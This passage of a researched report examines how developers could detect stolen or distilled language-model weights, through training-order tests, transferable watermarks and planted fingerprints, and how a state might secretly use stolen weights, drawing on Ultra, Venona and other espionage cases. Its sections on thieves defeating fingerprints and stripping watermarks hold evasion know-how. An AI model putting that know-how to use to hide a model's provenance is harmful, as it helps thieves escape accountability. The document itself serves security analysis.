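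Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models. The p-values were around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. For six other models with no connection to the Pythia data orders they tested, every p-value was above 0.1. The test also revealed that a Pythia model that researchers often use had apparently been trained on a different version of the dataset from the one in its documentation. The three models that came closest to escaping detection had all become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

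Running the test with eight million short passages would have cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for one of OpenAI's smaller models. The test also works, less efficiently, on a service that returns only text. With one reply to each of three million passages, it gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model.

This test protects against false alarms from convergent training better than any other black-box test. But a tiny p-value shows only that the suspect is somehow connected to the developer's training run, which is also true of a model distilled from the developer's. Kuditipudi and colleagues found faint traces of the training order in text that a model had written, though they needed several hundred thousand tokens to detect them reliably. A rival's model trained on millions of answers might absorb those traces. The suspects they tested were all modified copies, so the experiments don't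 show how strongly a distilled model would match.

### Watermarks that pass to other models

A developer can also mark everything its model writes. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models would do this to comply with European Union rules. When several next words would do equally well, a model normally picks one at random. In those Claude models, a secret key and the preceding few words will determine the choice. Readers can't see the pattern, but someone with the key can check whether a long enough text follows it. The marking applies worldwide, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

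A model that trains on marked text can pick up a slight preference for the marked choices, an effect researchers call radioactivity. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how to test for it. The examiner feeds marked text to the suspect model and records its most likely next word at each step. In a simple scheme, the key assigns half of all words to a "green list" that changes with the preceding words. A model that never saw marked text should choose green words about half the time, or 5,000 times in 10,000, give or take about 50. A count of 5,300 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The examiner has to exclude phrases that already occur in the text, because the model might be repeating them.

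*TextSeal* (2026) reports that three kinds of watermark, including SynthID, the approach Claude's watermark follows, passed reliably to distilled models. The distilled models gained 10 to 15 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, about the same as without the watermark, so a drop in quality would not alert a rival. Researchers have also designed marks to be easy for a distilled model to learn. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reports success with one such mark in mathematics, dialogue and program code. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the mark passed to the new model even though that model received only scores from the marked one, not its text.

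These watermarks are evidence of distillation, but a stolen copy may not show them. Claude's mark comes from how the program running the model picks words, not from the weights. A thief who ran stolen weights with an ordinary program would get unmarked text, and a model distilled from that text would be unmarked too. A mark also doesn't always mean deliberate distillation, since a rival could have collected marked text from public web pages.

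A mark's design determines whether a match can distinguish theft from distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate the original. In *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026), researchers put two marks on models that control robots, then trained new models to imitate the marked ones. In the new models, one mark could be detected no better than chance. The other, a repeating pattern that the new models could learn, remained detectable, with scores of 0.74 to 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A developer that wants to make this distinction needs a mark of the first kind in its weights, so that a stolen copy would carry the mark but an imitator would not.

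### When the thief knows about the test

A thief who runs a stolen model controls its inputs and outputs, and can try to evade a test by altering the weights, screening the questions or changing the answers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes as a thief might, including Chain & Hash. The attacks stopped every fingerprint question from working in eight schemes, and 94% and 65% of the questions in the other two, while leaving the models useful to ordinary customers.

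KinGuard came later and was not among the ten, but it is fairly similar to the scheme that failed 94% of the time, which plants facts about invented novels and their characters. KinGuard's survival under ordinary training is therefore little reassurance that it would survive a thief who is trying to remove or hide the mark. A black-box test that fails to find the mark is weak evidence that a rival is innocent, particularly if the rival has the skill to steal weights.

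### False accusations

Accusers can cheat too. Suppose a developer puts 10,000 prompts to its own model and to a competitor's, and the two happen to give the same unusual answer to 100 of them. The developer could then present 20 of those prompts as its fingerprint and announce that the competitor's model matched on all 20. This would look like overwhelming evidence even though the developer chose the prompts after seeing the answers.

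The remedy is for the developer to deposit the test with a trusted third party before the suspect model exists, including the questions, the expected answers and the number of matches that will count as proof. It can also publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the test without revealing them. *Instructional Fingerprinting* recommends treating any claim whose test wasn't registered in advance as forged. Chain & Hash also uses a cryptographic function to assign an answer to each question, so the developer can't freely choose convenient pairs.

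Making an accuser register a test in advance doesn't stop them from designing one that many innocent models will fail. Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed this for image-recognition models in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023). They altered pictures so that they misled their own model and tended to mislead other people's in the same way. Although they assumed the accuser had to register the pictures before the other models existed, their false claims succeeded against every scheme they tried, and against a commercial Amazon image-recognition service.

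*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler trick that works against tests of general similarity. The accuser chooses pictures so easy that every competent model responds alike. In one case, this reduced the measured distance between unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for genuine copies. The paper proposes making the accuser fix a target pattern in advance, so that a suspect model has to match that pattern and not merely resemble the accuser's model. In the paper's experiments, this blocked every false claim and still identified every copy.

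These experiments used image models, and their success rates may not carry over to language models. With either kind, the third party can run the deposited test on many models it knows are unrelated, and reject the test if they match. Shao and colleagues note that there are still no mature legal rules for such a verifier, so developers would have to agree on a verifier themselves or persuade a court to appoint one.

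### How often a match is right

Even an accurate test can mislead a developer that uses it to search for a stolen model among many unrelated ones. Suppose there are 200 models on the market, one of which is a copy, and the test detects a copy 95% of the time but also wrongly flags 1% of the other models. On average, it will flag 0.95 copies and 1.99 of the 199 other models, so a match has only a 0.95 ÷ 2.94, or 32%, chance of being correct.

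Repeating the test helps enormously if the results are independent, meaning that a false alarm the first time doesn't make another more likely.

| Matches required | Chance that the copy passes every test | Innocent models expected to match every time | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 1.99 | 32% |
| Two out of two | 90% | 0.02 | 98% |
| Three out of three | 86% | 0.0002 | 99.98% |

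The cost is a greater chance of missing the copy, which rises from 5% to 14%.

In practice, repeated tests are rarely independent. The two Pythia models resembled each other because of their training data, and repeating the comparison wouldn't have changed that. Suppose half of the false alarms come from such lasting similarity. Then about one innocent model will match every time, and a model that has matched twice is the true copy only about 47% of the time. Running the same test a third time doesn't improve on that.

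The false-alarm rate matters just as much. Yang and colleagues set theirs at 3%. With 90% detection, a match in the same search of 200 models would be right about 13% of the time. Ten planted questions have a 1 in 1,500 chance of a lucky match, as calculated earlier, and would raise that figure to about 88% if the thief had left the mark intact.

A developer gets the strongest evidence by combining tests that fail for different reasons. Similar training data can lead unrelated models to give similar answers, but it can't reproduce the random order in which the developer's model saw its data. If a suspect model matched on both answers and training order, coincidence would be unlikely. Distillation would still be possible, because a model trained on the developer's answers might pass both tests. A correct answer to a planted question would add evidence against distillation.

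## How could a state use stolen weights without revealing that it has them?

Every test for a copied model requires either the suspect model's files or its answers. A state can withhold both by running the stolen weights on its own machines and letting nobody outside the project use them. The state would still benefit from the model's work.

Nobody has publicly documented a state secretly using stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it apparently didn't count smaller cases such as NovelAI's. Any account of how a state would use stolen weights is therefore inferred from what the models can do and how states have exploited other secrets.

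A leading model can run out of public view. The US government already runs one this way, though with the developer's permission and help, which a thief would not have. In January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to install a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network by late August.

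A state would also gain little by selling public access to a stolen model. Banerjee argues in a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, that a country such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. The developer could send queries to the public service and recognise its own model, which would harm the state's diplomatic relations.

### What a hidden copy is good for

| Use | Gain | Main needs | Possible trace |
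|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Faster progress on the state's own models | Many chips and skilled researchers | Progress that the state's known resources don't explain |
| Intelligence analysis | Quicker reading of intercepted material | Enough chips for the volume of material, and cleared analysts | Almost none |
| Cyber operations | Quicker discovery of software flaws | Skilled operators | Attacks on victims' computers |
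| Training data | Better domestic models at lower cost | Chips to generate the data and to train on it | Resemblance, if the new model becomes public |
| Study of the model | Knowledge of its design | A few specialists | A secret design feature in a domestic model |

AI research could be the most valuable use of stolen weights if the developer hasn't released the model. Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research five times as fast, which could help a lagging country overtake its rivals. At that speed, a year's work would take about ten weeks. The gain shrinks if the model speeds up only part of the work. Suppose researchers spend half the year thinking and programming and half waiting for experiments. If the model speeds up only the thinking and programming, the year's work would still take more than seven months.

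A state that runs a stolen copy for cyber operations leaves no record of accounts or requests with the developer. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. The lack of such records would add to the difficulty. Victims may still notice an attack and even work out that the attackers used AI, but this wouldn't point to a theft, because attackers can also use models with published weights. Attacks beyond the ability of any published model would be more suspicious, although the state might have built a strong model of its own.

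A state could have the stolen model write many proofs or computer programs, check which ones are correct, and train a domestic model on the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how a developer can do this with its own model, using extra computing power to get better answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies they accuse of distillation significantly shortened their development times and spent less on training. A thief could get similar benefits from its own copy. If the new model became public and resembled the original, the developer would probably suspect ordinary distillation.

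Researchers who work with stolen weights may expose the theft by publishing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026), Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, reviewed more than 80 papers and patent applications by Chinese researchers and found that several institutions linked to the military had trained their own systems on the answers of American models. A state that wanted to hide a theft would have to restrict what its researchers publish, which could slow their work and make the project less attractive to good scientists.

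A state would probably gain less from studying the weights than from using the model. Banerjee expects a thief to learn the architecture from the weights, but little else about how the developer made the model. RAND thinks a thief could learn somewhat more. Banerjee does say that if the developer trained the model on internal documents, a thief might get it to repeat some of their contents. A reader replied that current models can't describe all the methods used to train them and that their training data probably doesn't include such secrets.

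### Running the model without its makers

A thief saves the cost of training but must still pay to run the model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. He says running a large language model usually costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which he considers negligible by comparison. At half a cent per thousand, $78 million would pay for about 15.6 trillion tokens.

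Ord expects running costs to matter much more. Models that reason at length before answering use far more computing power per task. If each task takes a hundred times as much, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. A thief who wanted to use such a model as widely as leading models are used now would spend far more on running it than the developer spent on training it. A few hundred intelligence analysts would need much less computing power, so running costs are a smaller obstacle to a small secret project than to large-scale AI research.

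The thief also needs to know how the model's parts fit together. Nevo says that the weights don't always fully reveal the architecture, but he considers this a small problem compared with training a model. Answers on the forum page *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* are more divided. One person points out that the files usually list the model's tables of numbers, with their sizes and often their names, which would help a thief reconstruct the design. Another guesses that reconstruction could take one person anywhere from many months to millions of years, depending on how many new ideas the model contains. That person adds that getting Google's Gemma model to work properly took considerable effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the program. But both that person and Banerjee expect that someone who can steal the weights could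 also steal at least some of the code.

### Weighing a gain against the secret

As a rough rule, using a secret source is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the added chance of exposing the source multiplied by the loss that exposure would cause. Suppose a state would lose 100 units of value if the source were exposed. An operation worth 3 units is worthwhile if it adds a 2% chance of exposure, an expected loss of 2 units, but not if it adds a 10% chance, an expected loss of 10 units.

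Repeated use also raises the risk of exposure. If a state carries out 30 operations, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing the theft, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 45%. A careful state would therefore save the model for valuable work, or make sure each result has another plausible explanation. The Allies did both with Ultra, their intelligence from decrypted enemy messages, during the Second World War.

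### How the Allies used Ultra

Ultra was the Allies' name for intelligence from breaking the enemy's more important ciphers, including those of the German Enigma machine. If Germany had discovered that the Allies were reading its messages, it could have changed its ciphers and cut off the source. The Allies therefore needed to act on what they read without giving Germany a reason to suspect that they had broken Enigma.

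Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British intelligence in the war. *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993) describes how the British attacked supply ships in the Mediterranean. Before each attack, they sent an aircraft or submarine to a place where it would see the ship and report the sighting by radio. The Germans and Italians intercepted these reports and came to believe that Britain had 400 submarines, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft there.

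Commanders could act on Ultra only if they had a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation, that would explain their knowledge. Ratcliff adds in *Delusions of Intelligence* that the Allies often attributed the information to "Boniface", an invented agent in German command offices, so even the Allied officers who received a report might not know where it came from.

In the Atlantic, the British used Ultra mainly to steer convoys away from German submarines, or U-boats. Rerouting a convoy left no attack to explain, but the Germans could see that they were finding fewer convoys even though they had more U-boats at sea. So the British spread a story about radar that could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. They told their pilots to repeat it if captured and interrogated, and let captured U-boat sailors write home about it.

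Even with these restrictions, the Allies gained a great deal. In an earlier lecture of the same name, Hinsley (1992) says that U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month from March to June 1941. The average fell to 120,000 tons in the second half of the year, after Bletchley broke the German navy's Enigma. Allowing for the growing number of U-boats, he estimates that this saved about 350 ships. In October 1942, Allied attacks guided by Ultra sank 45% of the cargo being shipped across the Mediterranean to German and Italian forces in North Africa.

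According to Gilbert (2008), Churchill's biographer, Churchill did not knowingly let the Germans bomb Coventry in November 1940 to protect Ultra, as a popular story claims. The decrypts showed that a major raid was coming but not its target. On the afternoon of the raid, Churchill set off for a weekend in the country but turned back to Downing Street because he expected an attack on London. When the British learned from German radio beams that the target was Coventry, the Air Ministry sent fighters to protect the city and bombers to attack German airfields.

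### Why Germany's inquiries cleared Enigma

The Germans noticed many signs that Enigma was not secure. When they conquered Poland in 1939, they found proof that Polish codebreakers had read Enigma messages before the war. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, the Germans changed some of their procedures and then dropped the matter because they did not learn how the Poles had done it.

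The Allies sometimes failed to provide convincing cover. In August 1943, the Germans noticed that for about a week Allied forces had turned up at every place where U-boats had arranged to meet. That month, a German agent in the US Navy Department also reported that the Allies were reading the U-boats' orders. The naval command considered the possibility but preferred to blame radar and treason. After the Allies sank a submarine and a tanker in the Indian Ocean in March 1944 without adequate cover, the German navy gave each U-boat its own Enigma settings.

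Historians differ somewhat on how well the secret held. Hinsley says the Germans never realised Enigma was unsafe. Meyer finds that by 1944 they acted as if they knew the Allies were reading it, but thought somebody had betrayed or captured the daily settings. The accounts are consistent if the Germans recognised that messages were leaking but misunderstood the cause. They concentrated on protecting the settings and never replaced Enigma.

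Germany's cipher experts had an obvious reason to look for another explanation, because they were responsible for the system they were judging. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* describes a similar case, in which the Germans blamed careless talk and secret agents after Ultra helped the British find and sink the battleship *Bismarck*. An AI developer that trusts its own security could make the same mistake by attributing every suspicious resemblance to distillation.

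The Allies' silence also misled the Germans after the war. In 1970, Heinz Bonatz, who had led the German navy's radio intelligence service, argued that if the Allies had broken Enigma, they would have boasted about it. Ratcliff notes that a Polish book had already claimed in 1967 that Enigma had been broken. Britain admitted it in 1974.

A state has less reason to hide its theft of a model than the Allies had to hide Ultra, unless it hopes to steal another one. Had Germany replaced Enigma, the Allies would have lost access to its messages, but a developer that discovers a theft can't take away the thief's copy. Discovery would still harm the thief's diplomatic relations, and the developer would probably strengthen its security. Banerjee suggests that a state might therefore get only one chance to steal a model, though he would not be surprised if it got many.

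### Would too many people know?

A secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. Nevo points out that even if an AI company is 98% sure it can trust each of the 50 employees with access to its weights, there is almost a two-thirds chance that at least one will leak them. Similarly, if a thief has 50 staff who know about the theft, and each is independently 98% likely to keep it secret, there is only about a 36% chance that all of them will. Defectors have exposed other secret programmes.

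Ultra is evidence that a much larger group can keep a secret. Bletchley Park had about 7,000 staff at the beginning of 1944, yet the secret did not reach Germany. It did reach an ally, because a Soviet agent at Bletchley was passing decrypts to Moscow around the time of the Battle of Kursk in 1943, and Britain learned of this only after the war. But the staff had unusually strong reasons to stay silent because their country was at war. Ultra is also famous partly because the secrecy worked, so it is a poor guide to how often such secrecy works.

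A state can also hide the theft from most of the people who use the model. It could tell its analysts that the model is a domestic one, much as the British credited intelligence from broken German codes to a fictitious spy called Boniface. Some users might recognise the model's habits, but only the people who stole it, installed it or oversaw the project would need to know where it came from. If ten people knew and each independently had a 98% chance of staying silent, the chance that all ten would stay silent would be about 82%.

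### Would the computers give it away?

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity, cooling and specialised equipment. Training a leading model works best when the chips are in one place, but Ord points out that a finished model is much easier to spread across many sites, which makes its use harder for other governments to track.

Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. A state with 1% as many chips could run tens of thousands of copies. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power to reason at length, the number would fall to hundreds. Hundreds of copies could be enough for valuable intelligence work but might be too few to transform a country's AI research.

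A state that already has large data centres for domestic AI could run the stolen model in some of them. Even if another government finds these data centres, it can't tell from the outside which model is running there. The bigger drawback may be that the chips used for the stolen model are no longer available for other projects. A country with few advanced chips would have to decide whether the stolen model was worth more than the domestic models it could otherwise train or run.

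### How soon does a stolen model lose its value?

Developers release better models every few months, so a stolen model may be outdated if the thief takes a long time to get it running. At Los Alamos, about seven months passed between when the agreement was announced and when o3 was reported to be running. The installation may have taken much less time, but a seven-month delay could use up most of a thief's lead.

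The cost of building an equivalent model also falls quickly, by about fourfold a year according to an estimate Ord cites, as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. At that rate, a model that cost $200 million to train would cost $50 million to match after one year and $12.5 million after two. A thief who waits two years to use the model therefore saves only $12.5 million.

When Rodriguez raised this objection, Nevo replied that how much it matters depends on what the thief wants to do. He accepted that ageing matters in economic and strategic competition, but thought that stealing a model might still put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Nevo was more worried about someone using a model to do "something terrible". If a model can help with that,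 it remains dangerous even after its developer has made a better one.

The lead a state would gain from a theft depends on the best model it could use without stealing. If it can download a model that is only a few months behind the stolen one, as Banerjee suggests, it gains a few months. The "years" in Nevo's answer are more plausible if the state couldn't otherwise build or download a comparable model, or if the stolen model is far ahead of anything public.

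Some benefits of a stolen model also outlast its lead over other models. A software flaw stays useful until someone fixes it, and a state can keep using training data after it stops using the model that generated it. Ultra intelligence also stayed useful for varying lengths of time. Hinsley says that Enigma messages were useless a week late because they mostly concerned immediate operations. Messages between Germany's highest commands often dealt with longer-term plans and could still be useful several weeks later.

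A state that still has access to the developer's systems can also replace an ageing model by stealing its successor. This gives it a strong reason to keep the first theft secret, because disclosure could lead the developer to cut off that access. Once the state has lost access and its copy is becoming outdated, it has less to lose by using the model openly.

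## When have defectors, moles and leaks exposed stolen technology?

A state can keep a stolen model secret only if everyone who knows about it stays silent. Several Cold War thefts of secret technology came to light because someone who knew about them changed sides, or because another government read the thieves' messages. In other cases, the owner recognised something the thief had built from the stolen material.

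### The atomic spies

Igor Gouzenko enciphered messages for Soviet military intelligence at the embassy in Ottawa. When he learned he had to return to the Soviet Union, he feared what might happen to him there. He decided to defect and gathered documents to prove his value to the Canadians, according to The Discover Blog's *Igor Gouzenko and the Start of the Cold War*. He left the embassy on 5 September 1945.

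His papers named Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the atomic project in Canada. According to the Nuclear Museum, Nunn May had given his handlers small samples of uranium and information about reactors, the first atomic test and the stocks of nuclear material at two American plants. He confessed and was sentenced to ten years, but according to Britain's National Archives, he never identified anyone else involved.

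Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, went undetected for longer. He offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1942 and joined the American bomb project the next year, according to The National Archives' *ID card for Klaus Fuchs*. In his confession, reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said the worst thing he had done was to reveal the principle behind the plutonium bomb's design. He last handed over information in February or March 1949.

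American codebreakers exposed him. Soviet officers in the United States reported to Moscow by commercial telegram, and the US Army kept copies. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a documentary history published by the NSA and CIA, describes how a clerk replaced the words of a message with numbers from a codebook, then added random digits from a "one-time pad", a booklet whose pages he was supposed to use only once. Nobody can break such a cipher if the clerks use it properly. But for a few months in early 1942, the Soviet cipher centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages.

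When two messages use the same page of random digits, an analyst can subtract one message from the other to remove those digits. For example, adding the random digit 5 to the code digits 3 and 1 gives 8 and 6, which still differ by 2. Analysts still had to work out the codebook, which took years. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner, the chief translator in the effort later known as Venona, read a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists on the bomb project.

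Benson and Warner write that the FBI identified Fuchs in September 1949 with the help of a message that quoted a paper he had written, though NSA's *Venona Story* dates this to the summer. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August. British officers then interviewed Fuchs until he confessed, and he received 14 years in prison on 1 March 1950, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), from the British government's history blog.

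Other spies may have escaped detection because of when their handlers reported on them. According to the NSA, analysts could read 49% of the telegrams the KGB sent from New York to Moscow in 1944, 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% of those from 1942. Most of the code names that the analysts and the FBI never identified in these telegrams occur three times or fewer. If all telegrams from a given year were equally likely to be readable, and a spy appeared in three of them, the chance that analysts could read none of the three would be about 13% for telegrams sent in 1944 and 95% for those sent in 1942.

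### The Farewell papers

In 1970 the KGB created Directorate T to collect Western science and technology, with an operating arm called Line X. Gus Weiss, who worked on technology exports for the White House, was one of a few American officials who suspected an organised campaign. Weiss recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that a Soviet visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. About a third of a 100-member Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers.

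When Weiss and his colleagues asked for help, the officials who set priorities for US intelligence gave replies such as "no evidence" and "no sources". These replies were weak evidence about whether a campaign existed, because the agencies had no instructions to collect information on the subject and almost nobody reporting on it.

The evidence came in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated what Directorate T had collected. He volunteered to spy for French intelligence, which called him "Farewell", and photographed about 4,000 documents while still in his post. The documents listed more than 200 Line X officers and contained over 100 leads to Line X recruits. They also showed that Line X had obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters of what Moscow had asked for, including radar, computer and semiconductor technology.

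The United States and its allies expelled or otherwise neutralised about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. The CIA also used Moscow's list of unmet requests to supply altered products that would work at first and fail later. Weiss says flawed turbines ended up on a gas pipeline and doctored chips ended up in military equipment. He calls the operation a great success, but he is not a neutral judge because he proposed it.

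Even Vetrov's documents did not convince everyone that he was genuine. The KGB discovered his spying after arresting him for killing a fellow officer, and executed him in 1983. In 1985, when details of the affair appeared in France, President François Mitterrand suspected that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, meant to test whether France would share the documents. Mitterrand dismissed the head of the French service over this suspicion, which Weiss considers mistaken.

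### What the W-88 document proved

In 1995 someone approached the CIA, unasked, with a secret Chinese document containing information about the W-88, a compact nuclear warhead carried by American submarine missiles. The document, dated 1988, gave the warhead's size, weight and internal dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anemic Arsenal Clouds China’s Nuclear Threat*.

The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent this "walk-in". *The China Problem*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says that China had apparently chosen to reveal some of what it had stolen, for reasons known only to its leaders. But a planted document can still contain genuine secrets. *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, which reproduces part of a 1999 congressional report known as the Cox Report, says that analysts at the CIA and other agencies found American design information in this one.

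The dispute was about how much more China had. The intelligence agencies' damage assessment found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, and a panel of outside experts agreed. But the Arms Control Association points out that the agencies did not know whether China had acquired "any weapon design documentation or blueprints". Its *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* objects that the Cox Report could leave readers believing China had the designs of all the most advanced American warheads. The agencies were sure of design information on only two warheads, the W-88 and the older W-70.

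The document also became the main evidence that a spy had penetrated the Los Alamos laboratory. A list of dimensions is weak evidence for that, because it doesn't show who supplied them or from where. Similarly, if a defector brought a report describing the size and layers of an American AI model, the report could be good evidence that the design had leaked without showing that anyone had copied the weights.

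### When the copy gave the theft away

Near the end of the Second World War, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Union, which kept them. The Americans knew where the aircraft were but not that Soviet engineers were copying them. An early sign came in 1946, when the Soviet government tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes. That November a German newspaper reported the copying, but according to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, most aviation experts rejected the report because they thought Soviet industry was too backward to build such an aircraft.

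On 3 August 1947, three apparent B-29s flew over an air show near Moscow. Western observers at first took them for the three missing bombers. Then a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version of the same design, and the observers had to accept that the Soviet Union was building its own, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* recounts. If only the first three had flown that day, the innocent explanation would have remained plausible. Soviet factories eventually built 847 Tu-4s, as the copies were called, according to Russian figures cited by the Federation of American Scientists.

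American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company, discovered the theft of its source code much sooner. It supplied control software to Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker that owed or had promised it more than $800 million. Sinovel persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, an AMSC engineer in Austria, to steal the code, which he downloaded on 7 March 2011, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*. AMSC found its code in a Sinovel turbine that year, and an Austrian court convicted Karabasevic in late September, according to Power Magazine's *AMSC Former Employee Convicted in Sinovel Intellectual Property Case*. Sinovel also installed software made from the stolen code in turbines in Massachusetts, and the American builders of those turbines later helped the prosecutors.

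Even after the code was found, Sinovel argued in court that there was no evidence Karabasevic had taken it without authorisation, and blamed AMSC for protecting it poorly. An American jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018, almost seven years after the theft. Early discovery did not save AMSC's business with Sinovel. According to WGBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018), AMSC's revenue fell from more than $100 million in the first quarter of 2011 to $9 million in the next, because Sinovel had stopped honouring its contracts.

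### How long exposure took

The delays below run from the theft, or the first in a series, to when the victim's government or company first obtained strong evidence.

| What the thief obtained | When | What exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn May's atomic information | Between 1943 and 1945 | Gouzenko's documents, September 1945 | Under three years |
| Fuchs's atomic information | 1942 to 1949 | Decrypted telegrams, 1949 | About seven years from the start |
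| Western technology collected by Line X | From 1970 | Vetrov's documents, 1981 | About 11 years from the start |
| Information on the W-88 | Between 1984 and 1988 | Walk-in's document, 1995 | 7 to 11 years |
| Design of the B-29 | Near the end of the war | Air show, August 1947 | Two to three years |
| AMSC's source code | March 2011 | Code in a turbine, 2011 | Under seven months |

AMSC's case came to light fastest because Sinovel used the code in commercial products, where AMSC could recognise its own work. The Soviet air force could have hidden the Tu-4 for longer by keeping it away from air shows, though probably not for ever, since it needed hundreds of them. When the thief could use a secret out of sight, the theft mostly took many years to surface.

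Six cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and the table can't include thefts that remain secret. The victims were also to blame for some of the delay. Whittaker Chambers, a former Soviet agent, told the FBI about espionage in the American government in 1942, but the bureau did not question him carefully until 1945. At least two other defectors from Soviet intelligence were in the United States before the war, and Benson and Warner believe they also could have provided fairly current information if officials had questioned them in depth.

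### Why a service may know and not tell

An intelligence service that learns of a theft may keep quiet to protect its source. As with Ultra, the Americans feared that if they acted openly on the messages decrypted by Venona, the Soviets would work out how they knew.

Keeping Venona secret affected prosecutions from the start. In March 1949 the FBI arrested Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, who was the first person arrested on a Venona lead. At her trial an FBI agent testified only that a reliable "confidential informant" had raised suspicion about her. Theodore Hall, a young physicist who had spied at Los Alamos, was never tried. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government had too little other evidence and considered Venona too valuable to reveal in court, according to OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, a history from the US Energy Department.

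The secrecy also kept the information from much of the American government. The CIA did not receive its first Venona translations until 1953. In February 1950, the month of Fuchs's arrest, an official wrote a memo about the "Failure of the JAEIC To Receive Counter Espionage Information", referring to the committee that estimated Soviet progress on atomic weapons. The memo is listed in the CIA's *The American Response to Soviet Espionage*.

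Even President Truman may not have known about the Venona decrypts. CIA's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000), by the agency's deputy historian Michael Warner, describes an FBI memo from October 1949. One official had proposed telling Truman, but General Carter Clarke "vehemently disagreed". General Omar Bradley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Clarke and said he would personally inform the president if the contents required it. A year later, the FBI sent the White House one finding from the decrypts in "carefully paraphrased form". Warner thinks Truman probably never learned about the messages behind it, but the surviving records are inconclusive.

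Meanwhile, the Soviet Union found out that American codebreakers were reading its messages. William Weisband, a Soviet agent, had worked in the codebreakers' Russian section since 1945. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer secretly working for Moscow, received translations as part of his job from autumn 1949. According to CrimeReads, he had earlier helped Moscow learn of Gouzenko's defection almost immediately. In October 1949 Moscow began warning its American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee. But it had to be careful about whom it protected, because too many sudden escapes could have exposed Philby.

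The United States kept Venona officially secret until July 1995, some 46 years after Moscow had learned of it. Benson and Warner find the secrecy understandable during the Korean War, when military leaders would have been reluctant to give up any codebreaking advantage. They also note that it meant Americans argued bitterly about Soviet spying without access to the best evidence. The early fear of leaks was well founded, since Philby obtained the translations through official cooperation between allies, but it became a much weaker reason for secrecy once the Americans knew that Moscow had learned of Venona.

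An intelligence service that discovered a theft of AI weights would have to make a similar choice. Suppose its source is worth 100 units to it, and a warning is worth 20 units to the developer, which could close the thief's route before its next model is ready. If a full briefing adds a 30% chance of losing the source, the expected loss is 30 units, so the service should stay silent rather than give one. If a short warning without evidence adds only a 5% chance, the expected loss falls to 5 units and the warning is worth giving. The service may still say nothing, because it bears the loss while the developer gets most of the benefit. If it does give the short warning, the developer learns of a suspected theft but can't check it.

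An intelligence service may also see an advantage in letting the thief carry on. The CIA could supply Line X with faulty products only while Line X trusted its suppliers. A service with a source inside a project that uses stolen weights might prefer to watch the project.

### Would stolen weights surface in the same way?

Stealing weights can take far fewer people than Line X needed. Line X collected many kinds of technology in many countries, which took officers, couriers and a lot of reporting. A small team could copy a model over the internet without leaving its own country, and would have less need to send messages abroad that another government could intercept.

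Line X provides a very rough idea of how much the number of people matters. If about 200 officers knew of the programme for 11 years before one insider exposed it, that is one exposure per 2,200 person-years. At that rate, the chance that somebody would expose a theft within two years is

- about 1% if 10 people know;
- about 17% if 200 people know;
- about 60% if 1,000 people know.

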